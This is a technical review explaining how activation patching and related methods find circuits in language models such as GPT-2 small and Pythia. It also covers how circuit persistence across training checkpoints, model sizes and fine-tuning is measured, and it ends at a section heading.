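# Do circuits found by activation patching persist across training checkpoints, model sizes and fine-tuning?

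## How patching finds a circuit, and why the model it was found in matters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. In language models, much of this work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. Researchers find circuits mostly by activation patching, in which they copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and measure how much the output changes.

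A circuit found this way is specific to one set of weights, and developers produce new weights whenever they train a model for longer, build a larger version of it, or adapt it to a special purpose. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, pointed out that most circuit studies look at a model at the end of its first long training run, while most deployed models have had further training since. Saying that a circuit survives that training could mean that the same components still perform the task, that the same connections still carry the information, that each component keeps its role, or only that the model follows the same sequence of steps, whichever components perform them. One of these may hold without another. For example, one component may take over another's job while the steps stay the same.

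### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position and compares it with keys at earlier positions. How well they match determines how much weight each earlier position gets (how strongly the head "attends" to it). The head then brings over a transformed copy of the information at that position, called the value, in proportion to its weight. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately, and their hidden units are the model's neurons. Finally, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.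 A higher logit means a more probable token.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so it can directly affect any later component, even many layers on. That makes the model a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in its graph.

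### Patching one prompt

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 small. The prompt names two people, mentions one of them again as the giver of something, and stops where the receiver's name belongs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) uses this pair:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (answer: Mary)
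- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (answer: John)

The measure is the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's. It should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. GPT-2 small does this task well. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, or odds of about 35 to 1.

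Patching takes three runs. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the output of each component. Next comes the corrupted prompt, as a baseline. In the third run the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's output overwritten by its saved clean value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as the share of the lost performance that comes back:

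$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean prompt gave +3.5, the corrupted one −3.5 and the patched run 0, patching the component would have restored half the difference. The two prompts differ in a single word, so the test finds components whose output depends on who gives the bag. A component that only signals that a name should come next does much the same in both runs, so patching it changes little.

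Patching can also write corrupted values into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and call restoring clean values in a corrupted run denoising. They warn that the two can disagree. Suppose component C needs correct input from both A and B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs correct input from only one of them, restoring either one restores the behaviour, and corrupting just one does no harm.

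Patching a few heads can have a large effect. In one noising experiment, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of four of the model's 144 heads on prompts with the names' roles swapped, as in the pair above, and wrote them into the model's run on the original prompts. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured the giver almost as strongly as it had favoured the receiver.

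### Path patching and the circuit in GPT-2 small

Ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything later in the model, so it cannot tell a head that writes the answer from a head that informs another head. It misses things too. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time on IOI, they detected only one of the three heads that chiefly write the correct name. Wang and colleagues had used a narrower tool, path patching, which measures the effect of one sending head through chosen receivers only:

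1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head held at its saved output, except the sender, which gets its output from the other prompt. Record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, insert only that recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.

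The drop in logit difference in the last run measures the importance of that path. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that affect the logits directly, then for the heads that shape those heads' queries, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads that carries out a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

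The table lists the types of head in this circuit that matter for later comparisons, and one type from outside it. The label 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

| Head type | What it does | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attends to the token just before and copies information about it forward | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Duplicate-token | Attends from a repeated token to its first occurrence and writes down where that was | 0.1, 3.0; less cleanly 0.10 |
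| Induction | In a text of the form A B … A, attends to B and makes B more likely to come next | 5.5, 6.9; less cleanly 5.8, 5.9 |
| S-inhibition | At the last position, attends to the second mention of the giver (the subject, S) and turns the name-movers away from that name | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name-mover | At the last position, attends to the remaining name and raises its logit | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
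| Copy-suppression | Attends to an earlier token that the model is about to repeat and lowers its logit | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Successor | Turns an item of an ordered series into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday | Not part of the IOI circuit |

The other eight heads are backups, discussed below. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had already described induction heads, which continue repeated text. In the IOI circuit, their output instead points to the giver's first mention, and the S-inhibition heads pass this pointer on. So a head can keep its general behavior and still have a specific role in a particular task.

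How far we can trust the role assigned to a head depends on how that role was tested. For name-movers, Wang and colleagues computed how often a head that attends fully to a name would put that name among its top five outputs. All three name-movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. They called heads 10.7 and 11.10 "negative name movers" because these heads make the right answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later explained why. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love", and head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers the logit for "love". This suppression accounts for 76.9% of what the head does on ordinary text, where it mostly helps. It hurts on IOI because the name about to be copied is the correct answer.

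*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) defines a successor head as one that favours the next item over all others in the series for more than half of a list of days, months, numbers and letters. It reports such heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Results are less uniform when heads are tested by where they attend. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) ranked heads in three models by how strongly they attend to the current item, the pattern expected of a successor head. The top heads in OLMo 1B and OLMoE gave the current item at least 78% of their attention. In Pythia 1B, the top-ranked head gave it 7% and the preceding token 91%, although all three models continue the series about equally well.

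### Scoring every edge at once

Patching 32,491 edges takes one run per edge, and a study that follows a model through training has to repeat those runs at every stage. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from gradients, which measure how fast a loss changes as each internal value changes. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, EAP multiplies the change in $u$'s output between the two prompts by the gradient at $v$'s input on the clean prompt.

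The weak point is that a gradient is local. If the loss happens to be flat at the clean prompt, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even when corrupting it would do real damage. Hanna and colleagues therefore introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial x_v}$$

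Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $x_v$ is the input to $v$. The embeddings $e$ and $e'$ are the vectors that represent the two prompts at the model's input. $L$ is the loss, such as the negated logit difference, and $m$ is the number of points, which Hanna and colleagues set to five.

Suppose a component's output is a single number that rises by 2 under corruption, and the gradients at five points from the corrupted prompt to the clean one are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. EAP uses only the last gradient, so it scores the edge 0. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 0.34, by 2 and scores the edge 0.68. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the method needs a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one. This requirement suits short, template-like tasks such as IOI much better than free text.

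### From scores to a circuit

A ranking of edges has no natural cutoff, so researchers have to choose how many to keep. The simplest rule keeps the few edges with the highest absolute scores, including those that work against the answer, but these edges may not connect to each other. Hanna and colleagues instead select edges with a greedy search, then prune components left without inputs or outputs. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also got more faithful circuits by choosing edges that keep the circuit connected.

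Tigges and colleagues set the cut-off by finding the smallest circuit that retains at least 80% of the model's performance. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, keep the top 5% of edges. A circuit can grow or shrink between two versions of a model under the 80% rule, but the 5% rule fixes its size, so the share of performance it retains varies instead.

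That quality is faithfulness, the share of the full model's task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted or ablated (replaced by zero or by an average value). Hanna and colleagues run the clean prompt, feed corrupted values through every edge outside the circuit, and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

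where $P$ is performance on the task and the last two terms come from the whole model. Other formulas are in use. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with average activations, found that the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, and reported 87%. With the same numbers and a corrupted baseline of −3.56, the formula above would give about 94%. Percentages from different papers are not on one scale.

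EAP-IG is also an approximation, and IOI is one of its harder cases. In GPT-2 small, with the logit difference as the measure, circuits built from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8 on Hanna and colleagues' scale, while EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with another backward signal. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits shared on average only 23% of their combined components. It is therefore better to use the same method for both models when comparing their circuits.

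A circuit can also be highly faithful without being the only one. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name-movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the eight backup heads did much of the copying instead. Copy-suppression heads also limited the drop, because they had less to suppress without a predicted name. A smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one. The circuit includes only attention heads, even though removing every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Because of this redundancy, a search on a slightly different model could return different heads even if the model does the task in essentially the same way.

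### The ways a model changes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Most developers publish only the last one, but the Pythia models, which Tigges and colleagues tracked, come with 154 each. Pythia is a model family, a set of models that share a design and differ mainly in size. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, called the base model, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to learn.

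Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, which makes it more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function or a model of human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods can use full fine-tuning or LoRA.

None of this further training changes the model's layout. Head 9.9 has the same position before and after fine-tuning, though its weights differ, so a researcher can compare the two circuits component by component. A larger model has no particular head that corresponds to 9.9, so the researcher has to compare the heads by what they do.

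## What counts as the same circuit in two models

An invented example shows how a circuit's components, connections, roles and algorithm can change independently. Suppose a model is given sentences in which one name occurs twice and another once, as in IOI, and must output the name that occurs once. At an early checkpoint it uses four heads. Heads 1.2 and 1.6 each mark the repeated name. Head 5.3 reads the mark from 1.2, head 5.7 reads the mark from 1.6, and both copy the unmarked name to the output. The table shows three ways more training could change this circuit.

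| Change | Components | Edges between heads | Roles | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 now reads from 1.6, and 5.7 from 1.2 | Same four | Neither kept | Same | Same |
| Head 5.9 replaces 5.3 and reads from 1.2 | Three of four kept | One of two kept | 5.9 takes over the role of 5.3 | Same |
| 1.2 and 1.6 now mark the name that occurs once, and 5.3 and 5.7 copy the marked name | Same four | Both kept | All changed | Changed |

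The model gives the same answers in all three cases, so the change can't be detected from its behaviour. Someone who compared only lists of components would miss the heads' switch to marking the other name, although the model now solves the task differently. They would also see a loss when 5.9 replaced 5.3, although the steps stayed the same.

### Which heads can be matched

Further training keeps a model's layout and updates each head's existing weights. It therefore makes sense to say that "head 5.3 stopped copying names" between two checkpoints, or between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The shared layout also lets researchers copy activations from one version of a model into the other, a method called cross-model activation patching.

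Models of different sizes often have no corresponding layer and head positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists the layer and head counts of five Pythia models. The 160M model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the 410M model has 24 layers of 16. The 1B model has 16 layers of 8, so it has fewer heads in total than the 160M model (128 versus 144).

Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers of 16 heads, but their head numbers do not correspond. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary because their outputs are added together in the residual stream, so renumbering them would not change the model's outputs. Which head learns to copy names depends partly on the random initial weights. For the same reason, head numbers do not match between two models of identical shape trained from different random seeds.

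### Counting shared parts

When the numbers do match, the commonest measure is Jaccard similarity. For two circuits $A$ and $B$, treated as sets of components or of edges, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. When head 5.9 replaces head 5.3 in the example, the two circuits share three of the five distinct heads across both, an overlap of 0.6, but only one of the three distinct edges, an overlap of 0.33. Replacing a head also removes its edges, so edge overlap can fall faster than component overlap, and the two figures are not comparable.

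Some overlap arises by chance. Take two random sets of 26 heads, the size of the IOI circuit, from GPT-2 small's 144. Each head in one set has a 26/144 chance of being in the other, so on average they share

$$\frac{26 \times 26}{144} \approx 4.7 \text{ heads}, \qquad J \approx \frac{4.7}{52 - 4.7} \approx 0.10$$

If two circuits each keep a random share $p$ of the model's parts, their Jaccard score will be about $p/(2-p)$. That is 0.03 for circuits that keep 5% of the parts and 0.18 for circuits that keep 30%, so the same score is stronger evidence of more than chance overlap when the circuits are small.

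Unequal circuit sizes also limit the Jaccard score, which can be at most the smaller size divided by the larger. A circuit of 10 heads and one of 40 can score at most 10/40, or 0.25, even if the larger includes every head of the smaller. This limit matters under the 80% rule because that rule does not fix a circuit's size.

Containment avoids the problem by asking what share of one circuit also appears in the other:

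$$\text{containment of } A \text{ in } B = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

Here the small circuit's containment in the large one is 1, and the large circuit's containment in the small one is 0.25. But a large circuit can contain much of another by chance. On average, 40 heads chosen at random from 144 would include 28% of any other circuit.

Both measures count every part equally, so losing the head with the largest effect lowers the score no more than losing a marginal one. Tigges and colleagues also computed a weighted Jaccard over edges, which changed more smoothly during training than the plain count of components. For some curves, they averaged each checkpoint's similarity to earlier checkpoints, giving the most recent ones the most weight. Averaging makes trends easier to see but can hide a component that briefly drops out and comes back.

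### Testing a circuit in the other model

Instead of counting shared parts, a researcher can take the circuit from one model and test whether the same parts are enough in the other. This is transfer faithfulness. If $C_1$ is the circuit from model 1, and $P_2$ is performance in model 2,

$$F_{1 \to 2} = \frac{P_2(C_1) - P_2^{\text{corrupted}}}{P_2^{\text{clean}} - P_2^{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A useful comparison is the score of model 2's own circuit of the same size on the same prompts. Like Jaccard similarity, the test requires corresponding components to have the same numbers in both models.

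Overlap and transfer can lead to sharply different conclusions, even within one model. Makou and colleagues tested Pythia models on a copying task. Each prompt contains five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five tokens again, after which the model should produce the target. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training text, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. In each of five models, they searched for a circuit three times per condition, using fresh samples each time. Their search method, ACDC, goes through the edges and removes each one whose corruption barely changes the output.

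In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different token-frequency bands had an average edge Jaccard similarity of only 0.37. Yet circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands reached 72% on the rarer ones. This difference is consistent with the rare-token circuits being larger and containing a greater share of the common-token circuits' edges than vice versa.

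Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared only in one condition's circuits and added them to the edges that all five conditions shared. In Pythia-1.4B, this improved accuracy on the other conditions 97% as much as on the condition the edges came from. Adding the same number of random edges helped very little. So the edges were useful, but not specific to rare or common words. The tests did detect a real difference in small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. A low Jaccard similarity between two checkpoints' circuits is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism has changed.

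One weakness of high transfer as a criterion is that the result depends on what the researcher keeps. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. High transfer is therefore easier to achieve in studies that keep whole components.

Faithfulness scores also become erratic when the model barely does the task, because faithfulness is a ratio and its denominator is then small. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced extremely poor scores on single prompts largely to this small denominator, not to bad circuits. The same problem is likely at early checkpoints, when a model has hardly begun to learn the task.

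Transfer also does not show what role each component plays. In the invented example, the old circuit would transfer perfectly to the other model, even though that model's heads now mark the other name.

### Comparing roles and steps

Role scores test what a head does without using its number, so they work across model sizes. For heads defined by where they attend, Tigges and colleagues use a text that repeats a segment of $L$ tokens. If $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the scores are averages over positions:

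$$\text{previous-token: } a_{i,\,i-1} \qquad \text{duplicate-token: } a_{i,\,i-L} \qquad \text{induction: } a_{i,\,i-L+1}$$

The last two differ by one place because an induction head looks at the token after the earlier occurrence, not at the occurrence itself.

These scores do not show whether the head writes anything useful at that point. The copy score for name-movers measures what the head would write if it attended fully to a name, but not whether it attends there. Tigges and colleagues therefore also require that ablating the head lowers the logit difference on the task.

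The summed scores of all the heads in a circuit measure how strongly a role is present, but the sum can stay the same while one head replaces another. It can also fall while the role remains just as important, if fewer heads perform it and each has a larger effect.

To track the algorithm itself, Tigges and colleagues measure how much of an effect runs through heads with known roles:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in K} |e_h|}{\sum_{h \in H} |e_h|}$$

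Here $e_h$ is the effect of path patching head $h$ through a chosen set of receivers, $H$ contains all the heads that could affect those receivers, and $K$ contains the heads that pass the role test. For IOI they compute it three times, working backwards:

- the share of the direct effect on the logits that comes from name-mover and copy-suppression heads
- the share of the effect on name-movers that comes from S-inhibition heads
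- the share of the effect on S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

If the effects of name-mover and copy-suppression heads add up to 3 and those of all heads add up to 4, the share at the output is 75%. The researchers choose the heads in $K$ again at each checkpoint, so the share can stay at 75% even if every head in $K$ changes. The share therefore measures the algorithm rather than the components.

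The measure is more convincing when the role tests are stricter. For the earliest step, Tigges and colleagues accept any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, which is lenient, though they also inspected the heads' attention patterns by hand. Researchers can only use the measure to confirm steps they already know about. With a share of 75%, a quarter of the effect comes from heads that nobody has explained.

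### The noise floor

Activation patching finds different circuits in the same model when it is run on different samples of prompts. That difference is the noise floor, and only a larger difference can count as a change between models.

Repeating a circuit search on the same model and task can produce quite different circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time, on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Circuits from the same model and task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. The average was about 0.8 with newly generated or paraphrased prompts, so this variation also depends on how the researcher varies the data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard similarity under resampling is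 above 0.8.

Prompt wording can matter even more. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each prompt of a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within a group and almost not at all between groups. If a study changed its mix of templates from one checkpoint to the next, the resulting difference in circuits could look like an effect of training.

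Makou and colleagues' results show how to subtract the floor. In Pythia-410M, circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard of 0.430, a distance of 0.570 from a perfect match. That looks like a large effect of word frequency. But circuits from fresh samples of the same band averaged only 0.446, a distance of 0.554:

$$0.570 - 0.554 = 0.016$$

Almost all of the apparent difference also appears between circuits from the same frequency band. The remainder is small but statistically distinguishable from zero, so frequency slightly affects which edges the search selects. To compare two checkpoints in the same way, a researcher would find two circuits at each, average the distances between circuits from different checkpoints, and subtract the average distance between circuits from the same checkpoint.

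Much of the noise arises at the cut-off. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the true patching effect of an edge varies a lot from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. Average scores therefore shift a little with every new sample. If a circuit consists of the 26 highest-scoring heads, and the 26th scores 0.051 while the 27th scores 0.050, a tiny shift is enough to swap them. If five heads just inside the cut-off change places with five just outside, the old and new circuits share 21 of the 31 heads they contain between them, and the Jaccard similarity falls to 0.68, although no head's effect has changed much. Over many checkpoints, these borderline heads will seem to leave the circuit and return.

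A researcher can deal with this by comparing the scores themselves, trying several cut-offs, or keeping only the parts that most repeated searches select. In Makou and colleagues' circuits, 57–82% of the edges common to all conditions appeared in all three repeats, but only 1–2% of those specific to one condition did.

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) measured neurons twice at every checkpoint. The two sets of top neurons differed by about 16%, so Wilam subtracted that amount from the change between checkpoints. Another option is to divide the overlap between checkpoints by 0.84, the most that two measurements of the same checkpoint overlap. To distinguish neurons that really left the top set from those that were only near the cutoff, Wilam checked whether a neuron's score fell by more than the difference between its two measurements.

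Faithfulness needs a floor as well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) resamples the same 200 test prompts twice, compares the two faithfulness scores, and repeats this 2,000 times. The floor is the difference that 95% of the pairs stay within. For sequence-completion tasks, the floor was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points. It reached about 122 points in one unusual case, where the full model did barely better than an empty circuit and the denominator of the faithfulness score was therefore close to zero.

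### Does the circuit matter more than a random set?

A circuit can also persist because the model needs its parts for almost everything. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

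For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's attention heads and MLP blocks and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. (They tried other sizes from 1% to 30% too.) The task circuit $S_P$ consists of the components that appear in at least a share $P$ of these single-prompt circuits. Reuse is the average containment of a single-prompt circuit in the task circuit:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

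To see whether the task circuit matters, they set its outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. But removing a tenth of a model usually does damage whichever tenth it is. So they also removed a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. Matching the mix matters because the searches favour MLP blocks. These are about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B, but between 26% and 49% of its EAP-IG task circuits. Necessity is the extra damage from removing the circuit:

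$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

If a model scores 100% intact, 80% with a random set of components removed and 30% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is 0.5, which reflects the 50-point gap between the last two scores. A necessity of zero means that removing the circuit lowers the score no more than removing a random set does.

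With $P$ at 50%, median reuse was 89% for EAP-IG circuits and 78% for circuits from relevance patching, so both methods kept finding the same components across prompts. But average necessity was 0.56 for EAP-IG and only 0.11 for relevance patching, which shows that a method can repeatedly find the same components without those components being especially important.

The circuits were not specific to their tasks either. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. Different tasks' EAP-IG circuits in the same model had an average Jaccard of 0.56, and in Llama 3.2 3B all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. A Jaccard of 0.56 between two checkpoints could therefore reflect general-purpose components rather than task-specific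 ones. Comparing the circuit with one for an unrelated task would help rule that out.

The results for single neurons were nearly the opposite. Median reuse was only about 4%, but removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons. Average necessity was about 0.5 with either method. These conclusions held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zero. Whether a circuit looks stable or specific depends heavily on the unit of analysis.

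They also used EAP-IG, with 500 prompts per task, to follow attention heads and MLP blocks across ten training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 272 such components. Eight checkpoints came from the main training run of about 4 trillion tokens. The other two each came after a short final phase, called an anneal, with about 51 billion tokens of selected data and a falling learning rate. Here they required a component to appear in at least 95% of the single-prompt circuits.

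Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. Most of the later drop happened between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main run, reuse was 19–26% on IOI and below 20% on every other task, and by the end no component met the 95% requirement for Boolean logic. The anneals raised reuse on the colour questions to 30–33% but lowered it on IOI to 7%. Reuse is measured across prompts within each checkpoint, so it does not measure whether the same components stayed in the circuit from one checkpoint to the next. Reuse can be high before a model performs a task well, since accuracy on addition, the colour questions and ARC stayed near chance for most of the main run.

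That low accuracy also left little for the removal test to measure. IOI gave the clearest results. The necessity of its circuit at the 30% size stayed between 0.5 and 0.7 from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main run, then fell to between 0.09 and 0.13 after the anneals.

The anneals raised accuracy on the colour questions from 38% to as much as 98%, which made the test informative. Removing the 30% circuit then cut accuracy to 28–30%, while removing a random set cut it to 38–63%. At the 10% size, removing a random set cut accuracy as much as removing the circuit, so even if the smaller circuit had exactly the same components at both annealed checkpoints, the match would mean little.

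## Four tasks tracked through training in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in the Pythia models throughout 300 billion tokens of training, and much of the later work on this question starts from their study. They concluded that individual heads gain and lose roles while the circuit's algorithm stays the same, and that we can learn something about larger models and longer training runs from a circuit found in a small, fully trained model. The evidence that heads change roles is fairly direct, but the evidence that the algorithm stays the same comes from one task and from a measure that would miss several kinds of change.

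### Tasks, checkpoints and circuit search

Eleven of Pythia's 154 checkpoints fall within the first 512 training steps, and the other 143 come every 1,000 steps. Each step uses 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. Tigges and colleagues measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but searched for circuits only in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion because larger ones required too much compute.

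They chose four tasks that are easy enough for small models and that other researchers had already studied.

| Task | Example prompt | Right answer | Corrupted prompt | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary, rather than John | Mary is the giver | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", rather than "she" | A woman's name replaces Paul | 70 |
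| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any ending from 33 to 99 | The start year becomes 1701 | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", rather than "is" | "The key on the cabinet" | 200 |

The first two tasks have a single right answer and a single wrong one, so the logit difference works as a measure. The other two have several of each. In the example about the war, 67 endings are right and 33 are wrong, so the measure adds up probabilities instead:

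$$\sum_{y=33}^{99} p(y) \;-\; \sum_{y=00}^{32} p(y)$$

A model that put all its probability on valid years would score 1, and one that put it all on invalid years would score −1.

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues scored the edges with EAP-IG and ran a binary search between one edge and 5% of all edges to find the smallest circuit that met their 80% rule. A circuit that passes is sufficient for most of the behaviour, but it can leave out backup parts like those in GPT-2 small. The best-known check for missing parts compares the circuit with the model under many different ablations, but researchers seldom run it because it is complex and takes a lot of compute.

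### When abilities and head types appear

All the models except the smallest ended training with about the same performance on each task. Once a model had begun to learn a task, it rarely got worse at it. Only Pythia-70M declined markedly, on subject–verb agreement near the end of training.

Larger models did not always learn sooner. On the pronoun task, all models above 70M learned at about the same rate, as did all models above 160M on the greater-than task. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves closer to that of the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar limit on how much size sped up learning in scores that Pythia's developers had collected on harder multiple-choice tests, including science exam questions.

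To look for a cause, they tracked four types of attention head that earlier work had linked to IOI or greater-than. They scored every head in each circuit for each role and added up the scores. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models became able to do greater-than immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which also support greater-than, appeared at around the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period, but their speed and strength varied more.

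These figures make the match across model sizes look more exact than it is. The checkpoint at step 512 comes after 1.1 billion tokens and the next one, at step 1,000, after 2.1 billion. The range from 2 to 8 billion tokens covers about four checkpoints. If induction heads formed half a billion tokens apart in two models, they could easily first appear at the same checkpoint. Every Pythia model also uses the same batch size, so the number of tokens is proportional to the number of weight updates, and either could determine the timing.

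Timing alone also cannot prove that the heads cause the ability. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to confirm that these head types matter in the Pythia circuits, which makes the link plausible. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides stronger evidence for one stage of learning by changing what selected heads copy. On a naming task, the Pythia models with 160M, 410M and 1B parameters temporarily do worse than chance because they copy the repeated name before they learn to suppress it strongly enough. Why copying develops first is still unknown.

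The total successor score in the circuits later fell, although performance on greater-than did not. This result did not fit the simple account in which heads form and then stay.

### The heads that changed in Pythia-160M

Tigges and colleagues then looked at single heads in Pythia-160M, plotting up to five of the strongest heads for each role over the whole training run. (Its head numbers do not correspond to those in GPT-2 small.)

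Head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model continued to do IOI for the remaining 270 billion tokens of training. Head 5.9 was the main successor head for much longer. It lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to show more of it.

Earlier studies had found that components stayed constant once formed, but their models had trained on at most about 50 million tokens. Head 4.6 kept its role for about 500 times that many tokens before losing it, so a short training run gives little idea of how long a head will keep its role.

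The scores for name-movers and successor heads estimate what a head's output would do if it went straight to the final word scores. In a swap, a head's score could therefore drop even though the head still contributes to the task. For example, a head in layer 4 or 5 could start writing something that a later component converts into the answer. Patching the head before and after the drop, while tracking its effect through later layers, would help to distinguish this case from one where the head has stopped contributing.

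As 5.9 grew weaker, 11.0 grew stronger. This is also a match in timing, and although it looks like a handover, the curves don't establish that either change caused the other. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance steady. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, but they compensated within a single run of the model, with no change to its weights. Tigges and colleagues left open whether the same redundancy lets training move a role from one head to another.

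Despite these doubts, the swaps show that a list of heads found at one checkpoint cannot be assumed to hold for the rest of training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) later found that none of the Pythia models they examined had the same three leading heads for subject–verb agreement at step 2,000 and at step 143,000.

### Testing whether the IOI algorithm persists

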